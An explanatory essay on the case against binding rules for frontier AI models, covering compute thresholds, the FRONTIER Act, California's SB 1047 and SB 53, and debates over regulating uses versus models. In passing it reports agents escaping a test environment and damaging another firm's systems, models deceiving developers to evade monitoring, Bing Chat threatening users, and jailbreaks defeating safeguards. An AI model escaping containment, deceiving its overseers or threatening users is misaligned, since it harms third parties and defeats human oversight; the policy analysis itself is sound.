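# Arguments against binding rules for frontier AI models

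## What the rules would require and the ways to oppose them

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The best known are the large language models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and the US Congress have drafted rules for the companies that build these models, because they worry that such a model could help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control. Some of the rules are now law. Opponents include technology firms, investors and elected officials, as well as unions and safety groups that want rules but dislike a particular bill. How much an objection applies to a rule depends on what the rule requires.

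### Models, weights and compute

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model handles text, code or images well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and may or may not also publish the training data and code. A closed model's developer can patch it or switch it off later, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

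Lawmakers need a way to identify frontier models before anyone knows what they can do, and most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause, would take a little under four months to reach it. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts both the original training run and later rounds of training toward the total. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and the relationship weakens as developers learn to get more out of each operation. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the law wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute until Congress amended it.

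The FRONTIER Act then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. Anyone who trains a model above the compute line is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would be in the lowest tier. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the design as aimed at a "handful of companies" and not at startups.

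A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty behind it, whereas a voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop with only some embarrassment. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is a voluntary commitment. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026).

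Several of the laws have each company write its own safety plan, much as it would under a voluntary scheme, and then require it to follow that plan.

### From publishing a plan to stopping work

The lightest duty is publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must post a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, tests for them, protects the weights from theft, and decides on release. The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given weapons help that is not publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Every frontier developer,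 large or not, must also publish a report with each new model, covering intended uses, restrictions and the results of any risk assessment. A developer that publishes nothing, or knowingly misstates the facts in a model report, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

California's SB 53 lets the company decide most of what its plan contains. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the plan within 180 days of enactment. A company could then break the law by publishing a plan that didn't meet them, which would move the duty somewhat from disclosure toward control of conduct.

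Developers must report theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, and any case of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. They have 72 hours to report once they have good reason to believe an incident happened, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if someone's life is in imminent danger. The reports go to the government in confidence, and the public would see only anonymised totals once a year. Missing a deadline carries the same penalty of $1 million a day.

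The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, allowed 15 days, which looks more lenient. But it also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident. Read literally, that could include every time a user gets around a chatbot's safeguards. The July bill dropped that wording.

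An audit duty gives an outsider access to unredacted records. The FRONTIER Act contains two such duties. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own published plan. Very large developers would also retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan is good enough. Under the Act, the safeguards must ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors ordinarily check compliance, but weighing a model's future benefits against the probability of a catastrophe is outside their usual work, and there is no settled method for it.

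A bad audit has fairly mild consequences. A very large developer faces the usual fine if it refuses access or fails to answer the findings, but the penalty clause does not list an unfavourable verdict as grounds for a fine. The developer must respond to the verification body within 14 days and publish a redacted version of the report within 30. The body must refer the case for a possible emergency order only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary, who writes the licensing rules under the bill, could still use them to make corrective action mandatory.

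Liability takes effect after harm occurs. A negligence rule requires developers to take reasonable care rather than follow a checklist, and they pay damages if a court finds that they failed to do so and that someone was harmed as a result. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, drew on this idea. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks, and would have let the state attorney general sue. The FRONTIER Act mostly leaves developers' liability to existing law, but it shields licensed verification bodies from nearly all suits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed.

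Liability ranks here as a heavier requirement than an audit because it is ongoing, while an audit can be completed. This ranking is arguable, since liability forbids nothing in advance.

An approval regime would make a developer wait for an agency's agreement before releasing a model, whereas the lighter duties let it release the model and answer for it later. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much of the way towards such a regime. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy programme that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. A developer that did not take part could not lawfully sell its models. Mandatory testing becomes an approval regime once the agency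 can reject a model that tests badly.

The FRONTIER Act has a provision that resembles a licence but is far lighter. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless the developer had paid a fee and had a current statement of its owners, addresses and contacts on file. The penalty is $10,000 a day. The section gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting a complete and truthful filing.

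The strictest rule is a cap or pause. A general cap would forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size, and no law or bill in the table below has one. The FRONTIER Act would allow pauses in individual cases, by letting the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission require a company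 to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it.

Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants rules near this end. Its November 2026 roadmap calls for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

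### The laws and bills in December 2026

The American texts have similar requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a data-policy think tank, found that the June draft closely followed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 on safety plans, model reports and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, split it into pieces for different committees rather than advancing it as one bill. The frontier-model duties became the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after its introduction and referral to committee on 23 July.

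At the end of the year, the bill was still being redrafted but had not otherwise advanced. Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

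| Law or bill | Who falls under it | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, reasonable care, shutdown capability, yearly audit, incident reports in 72 hours | 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for repeats | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, model reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
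| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as SB 53 | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, ownership filings | $3 million for a repeat violation | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly as SB 53 | As New York, plus independent audits and whistleblower protection | $3 million for a repeat violation | Signed 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; the strictest duties presumptively above 10²⁵ | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; above the line also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025; fining power since August 2026 |
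| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers above 10²⁶ with $50 million in yearly revenue; fuller duties above $500 million | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports in 15 days, licensed auditors every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft of June 2026, since split up |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10²⁶, in three tiers | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, yearly audit, licensed verification for the top tier, emergency orders | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order | In House committee; revision outlined, no full text |
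| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The penalties are harder to rank than they appear in the table. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the federal formula might be less stringent than the states', because the state laws do not clearly stop an enforcer from charging several violations on the same day. But the federal penalty could be higher for one long omission. A company that left its safety plan unpublished for 100 days could owe up to $100 million under the federal bill, and up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted a single violation. European fines rise with turnover, so a 3% fine on a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

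The accord's nearest counterpart in the table is the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, which also involves an outside auditor. Under the bill, the auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, the developer may not make the fee depend on the result, and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. The bill fines a company for each day it goes without the audit, while the accord has no fine for skipping one.

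### Four positions

"Against AI regulation" can describe someone who holds any of four views, and they need different arguments.

- **Against any binding rule.** On this view companies should face no penalty-backed duties specific to AI, at least for now. Its holders can still welcome the accord, or the June 2026 executive order under which developers may voluntarily share models with the government before release. This is the hardest position to defend, because the argument has to work even against a duty to post a document on a website.

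- **Against rules on models.** Here the objection is to regulating the technology itself, and the law should attach to what people do with it, such as fraud or biased hiring. Someone who thinks so may favour strict binding rules on those uses.

- **Against a particular duty.** Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system for verification organizations and then enacted SB 384, which only orders a study of one, as Future of Privacy Forum recounts. A legislator who balked at the licences may have no quarrel with published safety plans.

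- **Against a particular level of government.** The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a state AI law because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reported. The group wants one national standard instead.

Some people who hold the last position want more regulation. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but opposed the June draft because it would displace state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but also objected to its preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A count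 of the draft's opponents would group both of them with people who think it regulates too much.

One way to tell the positions apart is to ask what would satisfy the objector. A company that opposes an audit requirement in Illinois because fifty states might each write their own should accept a single federal requirement. If it opposes that too, it objects to the audits themselves.

An argument that works against one rule can have no force against another. One example is the claim that nobody can yet reliably test whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit 50 models to an agency and two are dangerous. The agency's test flags one of the two, along with six of the 48 harmless ones. An approval regime that relied on the test would block six harmless models and one dangerous one, and would officially approve the other dangerous one. If real tests are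 that poor, this is a strong argument against making release depend on them.

The same claim that defeated the approval regime is no objection to a duty to publish test results, because no part of that duty relies on the tests being right. Developers release all fifty models and publish what they tested and what they found, so outside researchers can see how weak the tests are. If anything, the claim gives outsiders more reason to want the results.

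The claim does weaken the case for some of the duties in between. It doesn't undermine a yearly check that a company followed its own plan, because the auditor can compare the company's conduct with the document. It counts more against the FRONTIER Act's licensed verification, since the verifier has to judge whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk and would need some measure of that risk. It also counts against emergency orders based on a test score, but much less against those based on an attack already under way. Anyone who also opposes the duty to publish needs another argument, perhaps that the reports cost more than they are worth or reassure people who ought to be worried.

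## The case for regulating uses rather than models

The argument for regulating uses would defeat even a duty to publish, because it concludes that lawmakers should leave models alone. It has four premises:

1. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose.
2. Harm arises only when someone applies the model to something.
3. The person who applies it is best placed to prevent the harm.
4. Existing law on fraud, product safety, discrimination and computer crime already reaches that person.

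The first premise is true of every frontier model, so the dispute is about the other three. A supporter of the argument can also drop the fourth premise and call for new laws on particular uses.

### Andrew Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera and runs an AI investment fund, made the best-known version of this argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter against SB 1047. He distinguished technologies, which are tools with many possible uses, from applications, which meet a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb built with one is an application. Inspecting the motor won't show whether the blender is safe. "Safety is a property of applications, not a property of technologies (or models)," Ng wrote, crediting the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash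 Kapoor.

In Time that August, Ng argued that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will put its motors in a bomb, so a law that made the maker liable would put it in an impossible position. His letter gave reasons to think AI developers can't rule out misuse either. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model by training it further, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) work on closed models too. This is a good argument against making developers liable for every misuse. But the final SB 1047 required reasonable care, which a developer can take without guaranteeing anything. A safeguard that stops most would-be attackers prevents harm even if a few get through.

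The comparison with motors also fails because a chatbot leaves its user much less work to do. An engineer has to build a machine around a motor before it is useful, whereas a chatbot is already a finished product, and customers use the same interface whether they want tutoring or malware.

Ng praised the Defiance Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes that the Senate had passed that July, and new Federal Trade Commission guidance on fake product reviews. Both show that lawmakers can write rules for uses. They are also some evidence against the fourth premise, since they would have been less necessary if older law had covered the problem. Older law does cover a good deal. Fraud is still illegal when a chatbot writes the letter, and an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whatever software sorted the applications.

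Ng supports some binding rules. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI, called for good regulation of applications and compulsory transparency from companies that deliver content to large audiences.

Rules on uses are not necessarily lighter than rules on models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many of them also impose duties before any harm has happened. Colorado's AI law of 2024 required risk-management programmes and impact assessments from companies that used high-risk AI systems, as well as from those that built them. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), the state repealed it in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law on disclosure and human review. A law on uses can bind every employer, bank and hospital that buys the software, whereas a law on frontier models binds a few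 very large companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also warns that enforcement against individual application developers could miss the firms with the most influence on the technology.

### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Newsom drew on the same distinction in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would have held large models to strict standards even for "the most basic functions". He also objected to using cost and computation to decide which models the bill covered. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

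These two objections support different laws. If the danger depends on the setting, lawmakers should regulate uses. But if some small models are dangerous, lawmakers need a better way to choose which models to cover, and the resulting law might well cover more models than SB 1047 did.

The objection about settings also fits some harms much better than others. It makes sense for biased hiring or a faulty medical device, where the danger depends on who relies on the output. But SB 1047 was about mass casualties and very large losses, and a person could seek help with a pathogen from a laptop at home, a setting that no list of high-risk workplaces would include.

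Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 gives little support to opponents of all binding rules. He agreed with the bill's author that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that safety protocols "must be adopted". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold, adds a revenue test and imposes lighter duties. Evidently he could accept the threshold once the duties were lighter. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had refused to believe that the governor really found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. But that doubt is about Newsom's motive and doesn't affect whether his objections are sound.

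### Whether training compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the technical case against using compute to trigger regulation. It disputes both assumptions behind a compute threshold, that more compute brings more capability and that more capability brings more risk. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, at the time, and Cohere turned her essay into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

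Her evidence on capability is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The usual rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 7 × 10²³ operations, while a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens would need about 4 × 10²³. Since a small model that beats a large one may have used more compute, the leaderboard results are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear.

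Hooker's point about inference is stronger. Inference is the computation a model does when someone uses it, rather than during training. A model can write out long chains of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best, and it does better without further training. Hooker cited an estimate that such techniques, together with others applied after the main training run, bring gains of 5 to 20 times. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, interpret the same research as showing gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained with 10²⁶, though its training compute would still be far below the American threshold. Larger models benefit from these techniques too, so the order of models by capability might not change much, but a fixed compute threshold would no longer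 correspond to a fixed level of danger.

Legislators have not closed this gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing regimes with compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty tied to inference. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, creates a second gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation can produce comparable capability with much less compute, which could keep a model below the threshold.

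On the link between capability and risk, Hooker observed that two models can have the same operation count even if only one has had safety training. The count also omits the tools and other models that a system can use.

### A threshold as a filter

The main reply is that a compute threshold only selects which developers to examine. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They recommend it as an initial filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. In their view, crossing the threshold should trigger notification, tests and a risk assessment, and the results should help decide which safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not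 settle whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to the point about small models catching up. It argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new danger will probably appear in them first. If so, examining the largest models gives some warning before smaller models pose the same danger.

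The strength of this reply depends on what a law requires once a model crosses the threshold. The FRONTIER Act mostly uses the threshold as a filter, since crossing it is not enough by itself for an order to suspend a model. SB 1047 attached more to the threshold, since any model that crossed it needed a shutdown capability regardless of its test results. Hooker's critique is therefore much more damaging to SB 1047's design than to the FRONTIER Act's.

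The reply does not help with the models that the filter misses. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers one more reason to economise on compute, since doing so lets them avoid scrutiny. Compute is already expensive, so the extra incentive is probably small unless the duties are heavy. The larger problem is that the threshold needs to move both ways. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that a median of 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. A regulator facing that many would want to raise the threshold, but better techniques would also be making models below it more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

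### Other triggers

Lawmakers could use something other than compute, or add to it. The main candidates fail in different places:

| Trigger | When it becomes known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses distilled models and gains from inference |
| Revenue or spending | From company accounts | Revenue misses a capable laboratory with few sales |
| Measured capability | After training and testing | Someone must first choose which models to test |
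| Number of users | After release | Misses a model with one malicious user |
| Rank on an index of several measures | After a comparison with other models | Selects the same share of models in a safe year and a dangerous one |

Ng prefers to judge risk by the number of users, because a company chatting with 100 million people can do more damage than a research project with 100 users. This measure suits disinformation, which does more harm the further it spreads, but not a weapon that one person could build. Hooker proposes an index that would direct auditors to roughly the top 5 to 10% of models.

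Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers worry about, and it may work best as a second stage, with compute determining which models are tested and the test results determining which duties apply. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the EU's AI Act already leaves room for this by letting benchmarks and other technical tools count towards a model's classification. A distilled model below the EU's compute threshold might therefore still face the stricter duties. General benchmarks would miss some risks, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall, and suggests separate thresholds for particular risks.

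Researchers disagree about what should trigger regulation of a model. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some favour compute thresholds, some would drop them, and some would keep them only alongside measures closer to the risk. All of these positions concern which models to regulate, so every row of the table is irrelevant to someone who thinks the law should not regulate models. That view depends on the four premises.

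### Three cases

The argument for regulating uses rather than models best suits a case like that of a fraudster who has a chatbot write fake bank emails. The model has no fixed purpose, the harm comes from what the fraudster does with it, and fraud law plainly applies.

Even so, the third premise is only partly true here. The fraudster is best able to prevent the fraud but doesn't want to, so the law has to rely on the threat of prison, which works less well as the number of frauds grows. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds a day. Under a purely use-based regime, the police would respond to each one, and the developer might face no consequences. If the model is closed, the developer can see the accounts involved and shut them down, so it is better able to prevent further fraud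 than anyone else who is willing to act.

Ng could accept a duty to do that and keep his distinction, because a chatbot service is an application even though the model's developer runs it. The case therefore supports a duty on the service more than on the model.

**A thief steals the weights.** Suppose intruders copy the weights of a closed model, remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Computer-crime law covers the thieves, but they may work for a foreign government or never be identified, so the fourth premise often fails in practice. The third premise fails completely, because only the developer could have protected the weights, and it had to do so before anyone misused them.

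An opponent can reply that developers already guard their most valuable property, but they guard it according to what they themselves would lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft is certain unless the developer spends $3 billion on security, and that it would cost the developer $2 billion and other people $20 billion. The security would be well worth having overall, but the developer would lose money by buying it. Governments require people who store explosives to lock them up for much the same reason, even though a thief would do the harm.

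A security duty also avoids Ng's objection about impossible guarantees, because it concerns the developer's own buildings, staff and computers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, proposes a duty to prevent model theft to complement rules on uses. Such a duty has no purpose for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights.

**An agent causes damage during the developer's own tests.** An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code, over many steps. Suppose one breaks out of a test environment and damages another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. It has no customers yet, and nobody has built an application with it. Ng's Senate statement describes a system still under test in a company's data centre as a technology, "not yet made available to any end-user". By his own definition, a technology has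 done the harm, so the second premise is false. Newsom's question about where people use a system doesn't help either, because the developer hasn't released it.

Defenders of the argument can say that testing is a use and the developer is the user. This preserves the second and third premises, because the developer chose the test and could have contained it better. But a rule for this use would govern how a developer tests and contains its models, which is the sort of duty the argument was meant to rule out.

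Existing law may not be enough, either. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access without authorisation, and in this case perhaps no one intended such access. The damaged company could sue for negligence, but a court would first have to decide, with few precedents, what reasonable care means in testing an AI agent.

The line between use and development already matters in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June House draft would let states keep regulating how people use AI, but not how companies build it. The draft would probably have barred a state rule on containing agents during tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI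 companies and a power to block unsafe models. If the duty covered work before release, a developer whose agent escaped from a test could be liable whether or not a court considered the test a use.

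## Whether the risks are known well enough to legislate

Someone can accept that the law should cover a developer's own tests and still think it is too early to write such a law. People who make this argument say that the catastrophes lawmakers have in mind are speculative, and that a rule written now would fix today's guesses about them in law. They think waiting would do little harm because better evidence is coming.

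Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the dangers of existing computer systems. During the fight over SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements to argue against them.

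### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Ng credited them for his distinction between technologies and applications. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't deny that AI could transform the economy. They expect this to take decades, because people have to build products and reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. They think their argument holds however fast the models improve.

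Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when it may actually be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's intent with disastrous results, in the same category. They argue that a system has to prove itself on smaller jobs before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at those smaller jobs.

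Opponents of binding rules also reject attempts to quantify the risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has either basis for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Opponents also argue that it is illegitimate for the state to restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, even if that belief later turns out to be true.

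Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than restrict models. Examples include better software security and screening for bioweapon ingredients. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open weights. If the weights leak, a society that relied on nonproliferation has little else to protect it. They also warn against locking in broad categories. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" may classify some uses wrongly, since the risk can vary more between tasks within a field than between fields.

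They still support some binding rules, including transparency requirements, reporting of adverse events and whistleblower protection, because they argue these help whichever view of AI is right. Much of SB 53 consists of such measures.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, bases his case on a forecast that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. His case weakens if these models keep improving, while Narayanan and Kapoor's does not depend on how far current methods can advance. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complains that talk of doom scares off the investment that would make AI safer. That could be true even if the danger were well established. Nvidia also earns more when other companies invest more in AI.

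*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the impacts may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Misuse is a more concrete problem for the argument, because an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They rely on resilience against misuse instead, but admit that the US government has been poor at building it. If that does not improve, declining to restrict models will leave hospitals and power grids without either restrictions or resilience to protect them.

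### Two errors and the price of waiting

Lawmakers can err by regulating a harmless technology or by failing to regulate a dangerous one. Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as an example of overreaction. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. That overreaction was harmful but reversible, whereas a failure to regulate may do serious and irreversible harm if many people die as a result.

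Waiting is worthwhile only if people can repair the early harms and the evidence arrives in time to act on it. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the evidence. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it will do $600 billion of damage. A strict rule would prevent all of the damage but would cost $50 billion whether or not the technology was dangerous. Lawmakers could also wait and adopt the rule only if evidence of danger appears before the damage occurs.

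| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 10% × $600bn | $60bn |
| Adopt the strict rule now | Certain cost | $50bn |
| Wait, with evidence sure to come in time | 10% × $50bn | $5bn |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of evidence in time | 10% × (50% × $600bn + 50% × $50bn) | $32.5bn |
| Wait, with a 10% chance of evidence in time | 10% × (90% × $600bn + 10% × $50bn) | $54.5bn |
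| Wait, but spend $1bn on a disclosure rule that raises the chance from 50% to 80% | $1bn + 10% × (20% × $600bn + 80% × $50bn) | $17bn |

Waiting leads to far smaller losses than the strict rule if the evidence is certain to arrive in time, but to larger losses if the chance of that is below about 18%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly object that nobody can justify the 10% probability of danger, but the case for the disclosure rule doesn't depend on it. If the other numbers stay the same and the evidence has a 50% chance of coming in time without such a rule, disclosure has the lowest expected loss for any probability of danger between roughly 0.6% and 31%. Below that range waiting is better, and above it the strict rule is better. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that still work if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and the disclosure rule comes fairly close.

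The table leaves out lock-in. The strict rule would cost more than $50 billion if it stayed in force long after everyone agreed it was pointless. Legislatures sometimes undo their mistakes, as Colorado did when it repealed its AI law after two years, and they can write an expiry date into a law. The table's figures also depend on a disclosure rule being cheap and improving the evidence. Its cost depends on the details, but there are reasons to expect it to improve the evidence.

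### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, which governs how developers work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that the less anyone knows about a danger, the more useful it is to require developers to look for it and report what they find. Their 15 proposals include registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

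Casper and colleagues doubt that the evidence will turn up by itself. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, which other developers could have learned from. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who advise businesses not to write down dangers, because an opposing attorney may later show the document to a jury. Some of the evidence lawmakers are waiting for may therefore never be recorded.

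The comparison with tobacco is weaker. It sets Lofgren's letter beside the testimony of a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without reasonably positive evidence. But the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence, whereas people who doubt AI catastrophes object that there is no evidence for them. Their argument could also be correct even if it suits the industry.

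Disclosure rules give companies a reason to look less hard for risks, because they must report whatever they find. Lawmakers can add a duty to test, as Casper and colleagues propose, but then the rule costs more and someone has to judge whether the tests were serious.

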